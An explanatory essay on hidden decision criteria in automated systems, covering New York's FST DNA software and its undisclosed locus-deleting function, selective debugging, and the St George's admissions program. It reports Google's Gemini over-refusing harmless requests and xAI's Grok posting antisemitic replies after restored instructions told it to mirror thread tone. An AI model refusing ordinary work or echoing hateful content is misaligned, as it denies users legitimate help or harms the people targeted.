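# Unstated decision criteria in machine learning systems: how debugging and training data bring them in, and how to find them

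## What is an unstated decision criterion?

An unstated decision criterion is a factor that affects an automated system's decisions but does not appear in any description of the system. Such criteria occur in ordinary software, where a programmer writes every rule by hand, and in machine learning, where a program learns a rule from examples. Lenders, courts and employers use both kinds of system, and the people affected by the decisions usually know only the published description.

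In an invented example, a bank uses a small program to decide on loans and publishes the rule in a leaflet: it lends to anyone who earns at least $30,000 a year and whose debts come to less than 40% of income. The program used to crash whenever an applicant left a box on the form empty. A programmer stopped the crashes by adding a line that refuses any application with an empty box, but nobody told the people who write the leaflet. Ana and Ben each earn $40,000 and owe $10,000. Ben has no landline, so he leaves that box empty. The bank lends to Ana and refuses Ben, who cannot find out why from the leaflet.

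Income and debt are *stated criteria* because the bank's published description includes them. The program can be written as a function f(x), where x is everything on the form and f(x) is the decision. A factor is an *effective criterion* if changing it alone changes f(x) for some real inputs. If Ben's landline box is filled in and nothing else changes, the refusal becomes a loan, so "has an empty box" is an effective criterion. It is also an *unstated criterion* because the bank's description omits it.

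*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines an influential input in a similar way. If a is the factor and b is the rest of the form, then a is influential if and only if there are values for which f(a₁, b) ≠ f(a₂, b). The words "real inputs" in our definition mean that somebody could plausibly submit both versions of the form. Without that restriction, every routine check against a negative age would count as a criterion. The word "some" means that a factor can be a criterion even if it rarely changes the decision. An applicant who earns $10,000 is refused with or without an empty box, and most applicants fill in everything, so the extra line can decide Ben's case and barely affect the bank's overall figures.

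"Alone" does the most work. People who leave boxes empty may also earn less, in which case the bank would refuse more of them even without the extra line. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, puts the difference in the notation of causal modelling. Pr[Ŷ = y | P = p] is the probability of decision y among people who happen to have feature p, and it carries information about whatever else those people have in common. Pr[Ŷ = y | do(P = p)] is the probability after someone sets the feature to p and leaves the rest as it was. An effective criterion is a matter of the do-version. (Where a system's answers vary from run to run, as a chatbot's do, f(x) is a set of probabilities, and finding a change in it takes repeated trials and a statistical test.)

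A factor can be a field on the form or a detail such as whether a field is empty, the last digit of a postcode, or the length of an answer. The program's own code doesn't count as a description here, because if it did, no hand-written program could have an unstated criterion.

### Bugs, bias, backdoors and chance

Many programmers would call Ben's refusal a bug. Enni and Assent (2021), in *Learning by Design*, quote a definition of machine-learning bugs from the software-testing literature: "the differences between existing and required behaviors". By that definition, whether the refusal is a bug depends on what the bank required, and the bank never decided what should happen to incomplete forms. The line does exactly what the programmer meant it to do. If someone had typed 3,000 instead of 30,000, the program would have a serious bug but no unstated criterion, because its decisions would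 still be based on income.

Whether a criterion is unstated is a separate question from whether it is unjust. A bank that announced it would not lend to women would be applying a stated but unjust criterion, while a bank that rejected incomplete forms without saying so might be acting defensibly. Datta and colleagues separate the two questions in their formal analysis, which first finds where a program uses a protected trait such as race, or a stand-in for it. A "normative judgment oracle", in practice human experts, then decides whether that use is acceptable. They justify the separation by pointing to American law, which excuses some uses on grounds of business necessity and does not treat a voluntary attribute such as hair style as a proxy for race, even when the two correlate strongly.

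A backdoor is a hidden trigger that somebody plants on purpose. It is one kind of unstated criterion, but the definition doesn't require intent, so a criterion can be unstated even when nobody meant to hide it, as with the bank's programmer.

Chance is harder to exclude. Training involves some luck, and one part of it is what statisticians call *variance*, which Lehr and Ohm (2017) explain in *Playing with the Data* as how inconsistent the predictions for one person would be if analysts retrained the system many times on different data. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) traces some of the luck to developers' choices, which it describes as mixtures of the intentional, the conventional and the arbitrary. An arbitrary choice has no predictable relation to the finished model, so developers can judge its effect only after training. Suppose the bank trains two equally accurate models that disagree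 about Ben. Nothing about Ben explains the disagreement, so it isn't evidence of a criterion. But once the bank deploys one of the models, f is fixed. If that model happens to treat people who apply late in the month more harshly, the date is an effective criterion for everyone it assesses, even if the next retraining would remove it.

### A postcode that stands in for income

The definition is harder to apply if the bank finds that applicants misreport their income, drops the question, and switches to a new model that uses debt, repayment history and postcode. The bank still promises in its leaflet to decide on income and debt. When challenged, it replies that it has no hidden criterion because it uses postcode only to measure income.

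The bank fails the test. Two people with the same income, debts and history but different postcodes can get different answers, so postcode affects the decision even though the leaflet omits it. An applicant who gets a large raise but stays at the same address gets the same answer as before, so income is now a stated criterion with no effect of its own.

The bank's defence would hold only if postcode and income were interchangeable. Datta and colleagues call one variable a *perfect proxy* for another if you can always compute each from the other. Real postcodes are nowhere near perfect proxies for income. If they were, no applicant could have a different postcode and the same income, and there would be no fact about which of the two the model was using.

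That settles whether postcode is a criterion, but not what it stands in for. Tschantz distinguishes two meanings of "proxy": *capacity*, which is how accurately postcode could recreate income or race, and *use*, which is whether postcode in fact helps to produce the decision. Capacity is easy to show, because there are so many ways to measure association that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and claim it for almost any feature.

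Knowing that a model uses postcode does not tell us what postcode stands in for. Datta and colleagues illustrate this with a series of imaginary banks that serve two mostly white postcodes and two mostly black ones. One bank lends in the two mostly white postcodes, and so uses postcode to infer race. Another lends in one mostly white and one mostly black postcode, perhaps because both are suburban, so its choice of postcodes is unrelated to race. A third starts from the race-based rule and disguises it by also making offers to people who have shown little interest in a loan and would rarely take one, until offers no longer correlate with race. At all three banks, changing the postcode alone can change the decision. Distinguishing the disguised bank from the harmless second one requires examining the program's intermediate steps, and Datta and colleagues prove that no definition of proxy use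 based only on the relation between inputs and outputs can satisfy a set of natural requirements. The definition of an unstated criterion is therefore deliberately limited to identifying the postcode, and leaves what it stands in for to further inquiry.

### How people build a model

In a hand-written program, somebody typed every criterion as a line of code, but a machine-learning model gets its criteria less directly. Enni and Assent distinguish the *learner*, a program that people design, from the *model*, which the learner produces from examples. People make decisions throughout, but mostly about the learner and the examples. Lehr and Ohm count eight steps and group seven of them, all before the model makes any real decision, under the heading "playing with the data". In practice, analysts go back and forth between the steps.

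A bank that wants good borrowers has to define "good" as something a computer can count, such as missed payments in the first year, loans never repaid in full, or profit per customer. Each choice favours different applicants. Lehr and Ohm give the example of a prison warden who wants to predict violence among inmates and could measure it as any involvement in the first year, the total number of fights, or the average number per year. They add that analysts sometimes pick the measure that is cheapest to collect. The final choice usually remains in the code, but the reasons for it and the rejected options often don't.

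**Collecting and labelling data.** Each past loan becomes an example, made up of the applicant's details and a label, "repaid" or "defaulted". Only people the bank accepted have such a label, so the model learns nothing directly about those the bank refused. When cleaning the data, an analyst can delete incomplete records or fill the gaps with a guess, such as the median (the middle value) for everyone else. Lehr and Ohm call these decisions "judgment calls", with no strict mathematical guidance. Deleting 100 people from a million is generally harmless, but not if those 100 come from a racial group with only 1,000 members in the data. Suppose the bank's analyst sets every missing income to the median, both in training and later in use. A poor applicant then does better by leaving the income box empty, so the empty box is again an effective criterion, this time in the applicant's favour. *Reviewable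 Automated Decision-Making* (2021) lists filling in missing values, changing data formats and selecting input features among the human decisions that can affect what a model does.

In fitting, the learner adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels as well as possible, by a measure of error that the analyst has chosen. The resulting model may use a pattern nobody proposed. In an illustration from Lehr and Ohm, a loan model learns that people with more than $20,000 of credit-card debt, no job and three to five children are likely to default, though no one at the bank decided that the number of children should count. The analyst also controls settings that determine which kinds of mistake the model tends to make. With a cost ratio of five to one, it would wrongly refuse five sound borrowers for each bad one it let through. That ratio is a policy on who is harmed by errors, and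 it may exist only as a number in a settings file.

Analysts test a model on examples held back from training, often a fifth of the total. De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, explains that this guards against overfitting, where a model matches its training examples so closely that it fails on new ones. The test can miss unstated criteria, however. A factor that changes the decision on one application in a thousand hardly affects the average error, and if the held-back examples share a quirk with the training examples, using it will even improve the model's score.

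**Repairing.** When a test or a customer reveals a fault, someone fixes it with new examples, a changed setting, or a rule added outside the model. Programmers call a local fix with no principled reason behind it a *kludge*. Creel points out in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that kludges can change a program's high-level procedure even when the program still appears to follow a tidy one. The bank's extra line is a hypothetical kludge, and New York City's DNA-analysis software contains a real one.

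**Deploying.** The finished model runs inside other software, with a form that takes the input and a cut-off score applied to the output. In the definition, f is this whole system, so when the form rejects an applicant, that counts as a decision even if the model never processed the application.

Public documents contain little of this. Many developers publish a *model card*, a short fact sheet on a finished model. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) compared these cards with a list of ethical requirements. It found plenty of information on intended uses and limitations, but nothing that met its requirements for traceability, which means a full account of where the data came from, how the model was developed and which artifacts bear on a decision. Internal records may be no better. Enni and Assent complain that developers tend to rely on hunches and best practice and document their assumptions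 poorly.

### What transparency has meant

The usual proposed remedy is *algorithmic transparency*, the principle that the factors influencing an automated decision should be visible to the people who use, regulate or are affected by the system. The phrase dates from 2016, but the idea goes back to the computerised credit scoring of the 1970s, and its meaning has never been settled. De Laat argues that any call for transparency has to specify what is to be disclosed and to whom, since showing a model to everyone has different drawbacks from showing it to a regulator. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 400 people and found that users, builders and policymakers broadly agree on what transparency is for, mainly accuracy and privacy. But 53% of builders thought current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 28% of users. Most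 participants were recruited online or through personal contacts, so the percentages are rough.

For unstated criteria, it matters which object is open. *Open code* means that outsiders can read the program. Anyone who read the bank's program would have a fair chance of noticing the line about empty boxes. With a learned model, the word "code" is ambiguous because, as Creel notes, there are at least two algorithms, the one that does the learning and the one that results. Someone can understand the first completely and have little idea how the second reaches its answers.

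An *open model* is one whose weights, the numbers set by training, anyone can download. Outsiders can run it as often as they like and study its internals, but the weights do not list the criteria it uses to make decisions.

An *open process* means access to a model's history: where the data came from, what instructions the labellers received, how the data was cleaned, and what was repaired and why. An open model does not guarantee an open process. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 points of disclosure. The average was about 40, down from 58 the year before, though the comparison is loose because 55 of the points were new and some of the others were stricter. Scores were lowest on the 34 points about what goes into a model, including data, labour and computing power. The average there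 was 9, and Mistral and Midjourney scored zero. Among the five developers that had released the weights of their leading models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 overall, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, which is below the average for all 13.

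## How can a fix made during debugging add a rule?

A local repair to a program, or *patch*, can add an unstated criterion, as the bank's line about empty boxes did. In 2011, New York City's crime laboratory added one this way to the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a program it used to interpret mixed DNA from crime scenes. Defence lawyers learned of the new rule five years later.

FST is conventional code, and the new rule is a single function that anyone can now read. A researcher can switch it off, run the same sample again and attribute any difference to that function. A comparable repair to a machine learning model may change millions of weights slightly, leaving no single function to switch off.

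The laboratory, part of the city's Office of Chief Medical Examiner, estimates that it used FST in about 1,350 cases before replacing it in January 2017. Few of those cases went to trial. According to defence lawyers interviewed for Pacific Standard's *Negligent DNA Testing Has Affected Thousands of New York Criminal Cases* (2017), most defendants with an unfavourable FST result pleaded guilty.

### How the program weighed a DNA sample

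DNA analysts compare people at a small number of places on the genome, called *loci* (singular *locus*). FST used 15. At each locus a short pattern repeats, and the number of repeats, called the *allele*, varies from person to person. Everyone inherits one allele per locus from each parent. As the New York County Supreme Court explained in *People v. Thompson* (2019), one person therefore has up to 30 alleles across the 15 loci, and a mixture from three people can contain up to 90. The analyst sees the alleles but not who left them. In small or damaged samples, some alleles fail to show up (*drop-out*) and stray ones can appear (*drop-in*).

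FST compared two explanations of a sample. Under the prosecution's hypothesis, Hp, the DNA came from the defendant and one or two unknown people. Under the defence hypothesis, Hd, all the contributors were unknown. If E is the set of alleles observed, the *likelihood ratio* is

LR = Pr(E | Hp) / Pr(E | Hd)

A ratio of 4 means that the observed alleles are four times as probable if the defendant contributed as if he didn't. The odds that he contributed also depend on the rest of the evidence, so they are not necessarily four to one. A ratio below 1 is evidence that he didn't contribute, and a ratio of exactly 1 is inconclusive.

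The program worked out a ratio for each locus and multiplied them:

LR = LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LR₁₅

Multiplying the ratios is valid if the loci are statistically independent, meaning that someone's alleles at one locus give no information about their alleles at another. A single locus can outweigh several others. For example, a locus with a ratio of 0.02 divides the total by 50.

FST did the calculation four times, using allele frequencies for Asian, Black, Caucasian and Hispanic populations. To protect the defendant, the laboratory reported only the lowest of the four results. It also described this result in words. A ratio from 1 to 10 was "limited" support for the prosecution's hypothesis, 10 to 100 was "moderate", 100 to 1,000 was "strong", and anything higher was "very strong".

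### The function added after approval

The New York State Commission on Forensic Science approved FST based on the laboratory's own validation study, which tested the program on mixtures with known contributors. The laboratory began using FST in casework in April 2011 and took it offline almost immediately. ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* describes a 2017 affidavit in which Eugene Lien, a technical leader at the laboratory, said this was because he and his colleagues had found a problem with the program's mathematics that could skew a result. The laboratory had parts of the software recoded, ran a "performance check" and resumed casework in the summer of 2011. It did not tell the state commission or repeat the full validation.

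The recoded version contained a function called CheckFrequencyForRemoval. For each locus, the function lists every allele that appeared in any of the repeated tests of the crime-scene sample. For each of the four populations, it adds up the frequencies of these alleles. If any of the four totals reaches 0.97, the function deletes the locus from the evidence and from every profile in the comparison. *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software* (Buckleton and Curran, 2020) describes the same rule.

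The fault behind this was that the frequencies of the alleles in one sample sometimes added up to more than 1 in FST. They never should, because the frequencies of all possible alleles at a locus add up to 1. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) suggests several possible causes, including contamination, errors from repeated copying of the DNA, and the minimum frequency that the program assigned to very rare alleles. A total above 1 makes the calculation invalid, because the chance that a random allele is not one seen in the sample is 1 minus the total, and a probability can't be negative.

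The patch deletes more than was needed to fix the fault. The function removes a locus where the total is 0.98, even though such a locus may contain no impossible number. The code comments include the threshold but no reason for it.

Suppose a sample shows five alleles at a locus, with frequencies of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.10 in one population. They add up to 0.98, so the locus is dropped. If the last frequency were 0.08, the total would be 0.96, and the locus would be kept as long as the totals for the other three populations were also below the threshold. The total therefore acts as a decision criterion whenever dropping the locus changes the answer. It was unstated because the laboratory's publications and sworn testimony had described a method without this step.

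The function could overstate the evidence against a defendant. In an invented case, fourteen loci together give a ratio of 200. At the fifteenth, the defendant has an allele that is missing from the sample. He could still have contributed if that allele dropped out, but this is improbable, so the locus has a ratio of 0.02. The full calculation gives 200 × 0.02 = 4, which is "limited support" for the prosecution. If the function deletes the fifteenth locus, the reported ratio is 200, or "strong support". Reporting the lowest of the four population results would not protect him, because the locus is missing from all four. The program also did not notify the analyst that it had removed anything.

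### What happened when researchers switched it off

Matthews and colleagues ran the released program with and without the function on the 439 two- and three-person mixtures from the laboratory's validation study. The laboratory has never released the 2011 code from before the change, so the version without the function is an imitation of it. The function deleted at least one locus in 104 of the mixtures (23.7%).

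The researchers first compared the mixtures with their true contributors. Of 1,245 comparisons, 36 received a different verbal label once the function was on. Three true contributors changed from correctly included to wrongly excluded, and one changed the other way. The researchers then chose 40 mixtures that they knew would lose a locus and compared each with 700 people who had not contributed to it. Of these 28,000 comparisons, 115 changed label. Matthews and colleagues count four true exclusions that became false inclusions and five false inclusions that became true exclusions.

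Those fractions are small because, in the great majority of comparisons, both versions gave "very strong" support one way or the other, and a ratio can fall from a trillion to a billion without leaving that category. Among the strangers, 294 comparisons had a ratio between 0.001 and 1,000 in at least one version, and 39% of those changed label. For true contributors, the figure was 17.5%. None of these percentages estimates how often the function changed a result in a real case. The laboratory made the mixtures under controlled conditions, and the researchers picked the 40 because the function affected them.

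The published version of the study concludes that the function skewed results towards false inclusion for people whose DNA was not in the sample. That conclusion is based on graphs of all four population ratios, but the labels, which use only the lowest ratio, as the laboratory's reports did, don't support it. For these people, the study's table shows 116 changes (its text reports 115), of which 73 were towards exclusion and 43 towards inclusion. Among true contributors, 24 of the 36 changes were towards exclusion. On this evidence, the patch if anything slightly favoured suspects overall.

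With the function off, the program wrongly included a stranger in 23 of the 28,000 comparisons. With it on, the total was still 23, but five of those comparisons were new. With the function off, four of the five had been exclusions and one had been exactly neutral. Someone who checked the patch by its rate of false inclusions would have found no change, even though the program had stopped wrongly implicating some people and started wrongly implicating others.

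### The dispute over the method

Lien defended not reporting the change to the commission by writing in his affidavit that it "did not affect the methodology of the program". He was right in the sense that the function does not alter the likelihood ratio, the multiplication or the allowance for drop-out. But it determines which loci enter the calculation, which is part of how the program reaches its answer, and the retest shows that answers depended on that choice.

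The laboratory also called the criticisms of its code stylistic, not substantive, and its general counsel told a federal judge in October 2017 that the laboratory still stood behind the science. Another defence, reported in the Southeast Missourian's *DNA lab techniques pioneered in New York now under fire* (2017), was that the state's oversight body had intensively reviewed and approved each technique, but the approval came before the function existed.

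For the performance check, the laboratory compared the old and new versions on only twelve samples, two of which lost one locus each. *Quantifying the Impact of Post-Validation Modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)* (Adams, Lorenz and colleagues, 2019) adds that the laboratory used four more samples in 2013, none of which lost a locus. Only two samples therefore triggered the new rule, although the laboratory already had more than a hundred that would have triggered it. When its scientists submitted their validation study to a journal after the change, they mentioned neither the defect nor the repair, according to *Declaration of Nathaniel Adams and Jeanna Matthews* (Adams and Matthews, 2021).

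*An examination of aspects of the probabilistic genotyping tool* (Gasston, Kruijver and colleagues, 2020) tested more systematically whom the function helped, using a near copy of FST's model on simulated three-person mixtures. On average, deleting a locus favoured the defendant when the locus showed six alleles but not when it showed five. Deletion also usually favoured people whose own alleles were rare and often harmed people whose alleles were common.

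A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose three unrelated people left a sample with six different alleles at one locus, and nothing dropped out or in. They have six alleles between them, so each observed allele came from exactly one of them. The defendant's two alleles are both in the sample and have population frequencies p and q. If he contributed, two strangers must supply the remaining four alleles, which can happen in 4! = 24 orders. If he didn't, three strangers must supply all six, in 6! = 720 orders, and the probability includes p and q as extra factors. The frequencies of the other four alleles cancel, which leaves

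LR = 24 / (720pq) = 1 / (30pq)

If both of his alleles have a frequency of 0.05, the ratio is about 13. The locus counts against him, so deleting it helps him. If both have a frequency of 0.30, the ratio is about 0.37, because strangers could easily have supplied those two alleles and his presence would leave only two people to account for the four rarer ones. The locus then counts in his favour, so deleting it hurts him. The function's sum uses only the alleles in the evidence, so the program deletes the same locus for everyone it compares with that sample, whether the deletion helps or hurts that person.

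Nobody could raise any of this in court while the code was secret. From 2012 to 2014, Brooklyn judge Mark Dwyer heard leading DNA experts argue over whether scientists generally accepted FST. He excluded its results, though most other trial judges kept admitting them. His later opinion in *Thompson* lists seven points on which the experts had seriously disagreed, including how the program estimated drop-out and its allele frequencies for Asians. The list does not include dropped loci, although the function that dropped them had been running since 2011.

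It came to light in the federal prosecution of Kevin Johnson for gun possession. FST had given a ratio of 156 for the DNA on one gun and 66 million for the other. In 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni ordered the laboratory to show the code to the defence, whose expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that the program discarded data without necessarily alerting its users. Prosecutors withdrew the DNA evidence shortly before a hearing on whether to admit it, but Johnson later pleaded guilty. Caproni unsealed the code in October 2017 at the request of the news organisation ProPublica, which published it.

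In 2020, New York's highest court held in *People v Williams* (Fahey, 2020), a murder case, that the trial judge should not have admitted FST evidence without first holding a hearing on whether scientists accepted it. The court let the conviction stand because the other evidence was strong enough. It objected that FST's sole developer was also its sole user, which it called "an invitation to bias". *The New York Court of Appeals Returns* (2022) notes that the court did not hold the program's results necessarily inadmissible. The court's reasoning concerned the lack of outside scrutiny, not the deleted loci.

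### Debugging until the answer looks right

Matthews and colleagues found no sign that the laboratory had set out to disadvantage defendants. They blame a readiness to apply "sloppy fixes". But a program can also end up favoring some results when every fix is careful and correct, because programmers repair only the faults they notice. They tend to look for faults when a result surprises them and stop once it seems right. Through this *selective debugging*, they judge the program by whether its results match their expectations.

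Suppose the bank from the earlier example has a program with 40 faults. Ten wrongly refuse long-standing customers, ten wrongly accept them, and the other twenty affect new customers in the same way. The staff expect long-standing customers to be good borrowers, so they investigate whenever the program refuses one. Over a year they find all ten faults behind the wrong refusals and repair them correctly. They never investigate acceptances, or refusals of new customers, which don't surprise them. The program now makes only wrong acceptances with long-standing customers, but still makes both wrong acceptances and wrong refusals with new ones. How long someone has been a customer can therefore affect the decision, even though no patch mentions it and an auditor who reviewed the repairs one by one would approve them all.

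The physicist Richard Feynman described the same pattern in his 1974 lecture *Cargo Cult Science*. Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge was slightly too low. Over the years, later measurements rose gradually towards the correct value instead of reaching it at once. According to Feynman, experimenters who got a number well above Millikan's assumed something was wrong and searched until they found a reason, while those who got a number close to his searched less hard.

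Forensic software is especially prone to this because its results usually can't be checked against a correct answer. Even when scientists know who contributed to a mixture, they can't independently determine whether the likelihood ratio should be 400 or 4,000. A negative probability is obviously an error, but a ratio of 200 that should have been 4 looks like any other result.

Some faults never produce a surprising result. *Declaration of Dr. Mats Heimdahl and Dr. Jeanna Matthews* (2020) cites a jury-selection program in which a mistyped parameter excluded the postcodes where most African Americans lived. Each list of jurors would have looked ordinary. Officials found the error only after a broad statistical analysis prompted an internal investigation.

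More testing of the usual kind may not help much. Heimdahl and Matthews, whom the defence had hired in a case about a rival DNA program, distinguish *validation*, checking whether the developers built the right system, from *verification*, checking whether they built the system right. In a validation study, testers run a limited number of examples and check that the results are sensible. The declaration compares this with testing a crane. If a crane can lift a heavy boat, it can lift a lighter one, whatever the boat's colour. Testers can't assume the same of software, because a line of code can make an exception for red boats. FST's function made its exception at 0.97, so a test on one side of that number doesn't show how the function behaves on the other.

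In *Blind Analysis* (*Nature*, 2015), the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter recommended a remedy for selective debugging that particle physicists and cosmologists already used. A computer program alters the data before the researchers see them, for instance by adding a secret constant to every value or swapping the labels on the groups. The researchers write and debug their analysis on the altered data, so they can't tell whether a correction brings the answer closer to the one they hoped for. They see the real result only after agreeing that they are confident enough in the analysis to publish whatever it shows.

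The crime laboratory could have repaired FST in a similar way, by having its programmers work on the validation mixtures without knowing which profiles belonged to true contributors and which to strangers. They would have seen which ratios a proposed threshold raised or lowered, but not whether those were the changes they wanted. They would have had to choose the threshold on other grounds, such as how often the total exceeded 1, before seeing the labels.

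Blinding only partly solves the problem of unstated criteria. No public evidence shows that the laboratory chose 0.97 because of the results that number produced, and programmers working blind might have chosen it too. Blinding keeps programmers' expectations about the answer from affecting when they stop looking for faults. It doesn't show that a repair is sound or add the repair to the published description, so each change also needs fresh validation and an entry in a change log. Blinding is also harder once a system is in use, because faults are then reported as complaints about particular results, and whoever investigates a complaint knows which answer the complainant wanted.

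### Patches to Gemini and Grok

Developers can patch a *generative model*, which produces text or images on request, without writing new program logic. They can add an instruction in plain English to the text that the model processes before each reply, as OpenAI did to keep a model from bringing up goblins. They can also *tune* the model, which means adjusting its behaviour through further training or other settings, or reweight the data it learns from. These repairs are quick, but their scope is hard to predict. It is impossible to tell from an English instruction every request the model will apply it to, whereas anyone who has FST's code can work out exactly which loci the function will delete.

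Google had this problem with its Gemini chatbot in February 2024. Soon after Gemini began generating images of people, users posted historically inaccurate results, including Second World War German soldiers of several races. Google suspended the generation of images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, explained the failure in a post titled *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024).

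Google tuned the feature to show a range of people because, Raghavan wrote, someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want people of only one ethnicity. The tuning failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those that specified a historical setting. The intended rule was to vary people's appearance when the request left it open, but the system sometimes followed a broader rule and varied it even when the request had settled it. Raghavan also wrote that the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive. A user could have discovered either rule only by making a request that triggered it.

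xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, had a worse failure in July 2025. Grok's account on the social network X, which replies to users' posts, began to publish antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler. xAI apologised a few days later and gave a fairly detailed explanation in a series of posts. On 7 July an update to code that ran before the language model had brought back a set of discarded instructions, which stayed active for about 16 hours. The language model itself had not changed.

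xAI did not explain what the update was for, but the wording of the old instructions makes their purpose fairly clear. They were a remedy for dull replies. Grok was to avoid stating the obvious, to answer like a human, to keep its replies engaging and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Another line told it not to worry about offending people who were "politically correct". In a friendly conversation such instructions might produce a livelier reply. In a thread that already contained hate speech, they amounted to a rule that Grok should match it. xAI concluded that the instructions had led Grok to give more weight to earlier posts in a thread than to answering responsibly or refusing. The tone of other people's posts had become an effective criterion for whether Grok would write something hateful.

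Both explanations come from the companies responsible, and neither company released the tests behind its account. xAI's explanation is easier to assess because the company named the lines it held responsible and described how it found them. Its engineers removed parts of the instructions and observed how the replies changed, much as Matthews and colleagues had disabled one function in FST. xAI then deleted the outdated code and promised to publish the new instructions for Grok's account.

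## How do past decisions and proxy labels pass on criteria?

Unstated criteria can also enter a system through its training examples. If a bank trains a model on its loan officers' past decisions, the model learns the rules the officers actually followed, including any they would deny using.

### Why a model recovers the deciders' real rules

For each past applicant i, the learner receives the features xᵢ and the decision dᵢ. It then searches for the function f with the smallest total error, for example

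Σ (dᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

With enough examples, the best f gives each new applicant the average decision that similar past applicants received, E[D | X = x]. This calculation uses neither the bank's lending manual nor the officers' reasons. If the officers marked down applicants who were born abroad, those applicants' average mark is lower, and a model that ignores this makes larger errors in predicting their marks. Random lapses, such as a harsh mark on a bad morning, tend to cancel out over thousands of files, but a habit that most officers share stays in the average.

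Suppose the officers mark each applicant out of 100, and the bank lends to anyone with at least 50. The officers say they consider only income, but they give one point for every $1,000 of income and take off 20 points if the applicant was born abroad. Three quarters of the applicants in the South district were born abroad, compared with one quarter in the North. The table covers sixteen past applicants. Its last column gives the marks from a model that the bank trained on these files after removing birthplace from them.

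| Income | District | Born abroad | Applicants | Officers' mark | Model's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | North | No | 3 | 40 | 35 |
| $40,000 | North | Yes | 1 | 20 | 35 |
| $40,000 | South | No | 1 | 40 | 25 |
| $40,000 | South | Yes | 3 | 20 | 25 |
| $60,000 | North | No | 3 | 60 | 55 |
| $60,000 | North | Yes | 1 | 40 | 55 |
| $60,000 | South | No | 1 | 60 | 45 |
| $60,000 | South | Yes | 3 | 40 | 45 |

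When the data include birthplace, a learner recovers the officers' exact rule, in which the mark is income in thousands, minus 20 for anyone born abroad. It gives district no weight because district adds no information once income and birthplace are known.

Without that column, the learner can only average over people with the same income and district. In the North, three marks of 60 and one of 40 average 55. In the South, one mark of 60 and three of 40 average 45. The best rule is now income minus 5, with a further 10 points off for living in the South. That new penalty is the old one multiplied by the difference between the districts in the share of people born abroad:

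−20 × (0.75 − 0.25) = −10

If everyone in the South and nobody in the North had been born abroad, the full 20 points would have moved to the district. Real models have many more features and can combine several weak clues to birthplace into a strong one.

Among the eight applicants who earn $60,000, the officers lent to the four born in the country and refused the four born abroad. The model lends to the four in the North and refuses the four in the South. One of the applicants it refuses was born in the country, so the officers would have approved the loan. The model refuses that applicant because of region, a criterion no officer used, yet the bank can truthfully say that birthplace is not an input to its model.

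Deleting the sensitive column is called "fairness through unawareness". In a 2020 *Nature* article, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus point out that most of the remaining data may carry the same bias, so the analyst has to choose between deleting nearly everything and keeping biased data. The article is reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

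A weight in the model does not prove what the officers had in mind. Suppose they had marked people down for seeming nervous at interview, and applicants born abroad were nervous more often. If the files record birthplace but not nervousness, the model will put the penalty on birthplace. It recovers the pattern in the decisions using whatever columns the bank kept. The same reasoning applies when developers train a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers.

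### St George's: fitting a program by hand

St George's Hospital Medical School in London did something similar in the 1970s without machine learning. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the people who assessed applications, wanted a program to save time and make selection more consistent. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the assessors rejected about three quarters of applicants on their written applications alone. About 70% of those interviewed got an offer, so most of the selection happened at the first reading.

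Franglen studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants, and wrote a program with rules to imitate them. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) recount in *A blot on the profession*, a *British Medical Journal* editorial, that the program was modified until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it was doing all the initial selection. The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth.

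The panel's past decisions supplied the bias, and debugging the program to match them kept it in the code. Each disagreement with the panel counted as a fault in the program. A version that ignored names would have rated some applicants with non-European names higher than the panel did, and a programmer who looked into those mismatches would have found that penalizing such names removed many of the mismatches. Franglen was trying to match the panel whether he put the penalties in his first draft or added them during the adjustments. If the panel hadn't discriminated, the same careful work would have favoured a program without the penalties.

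Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, discovered the penalties in November 1986 when he walked past an office where an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications. In *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder* (2020), Collier recalls asking Evans to enter one applicant as male and Caucasian, which gave a score of 19. Entering the same applicant as female and non-Caucasian gave a score of 37. Higher scores were worse, and Evans told him the first version would get an interview and the second would not.

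Collier had changed two things at once, so he couldn't tell from his test how much each contributed. He and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the school to Britain's Commission for Racial Equality, which later separated the two effects. IEEE Spectrum reports that a non-European name could worsen an applicant's score by 15 points, and being a woman worsened it by 3 on average. Together they account for the 18-point gap on Evans's screen.

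The figure that had persuaded the school to trust the program could not have revealed any of this. The Commission estimated that the penalties may have denied interviews to as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year. That is 3%, so a version without the penalties might have matched the panel almost as well. Admission figures alone could not have revealed the problem either. Lowry and Macpherson note that 12% of St George's students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, and that such percentages mean little unless the share among applicants is also known.

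An internal review at the school noticed the rules about names and birthplaces, but Franglen assured the committee that they came from data on past admissions and would have only a marginal effect. When Evans raised concerns in 1984, his manager told him to keep the matter confidential. Many of the staff who relied on the program did not know what it contained. The Commission published its findings on 25 February 1988. Four days later, according to Hansard's *St George's medical school* (1988), a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its procedures. The school offered places to three applicants it had previously rejected.

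### When the label stands in for something else

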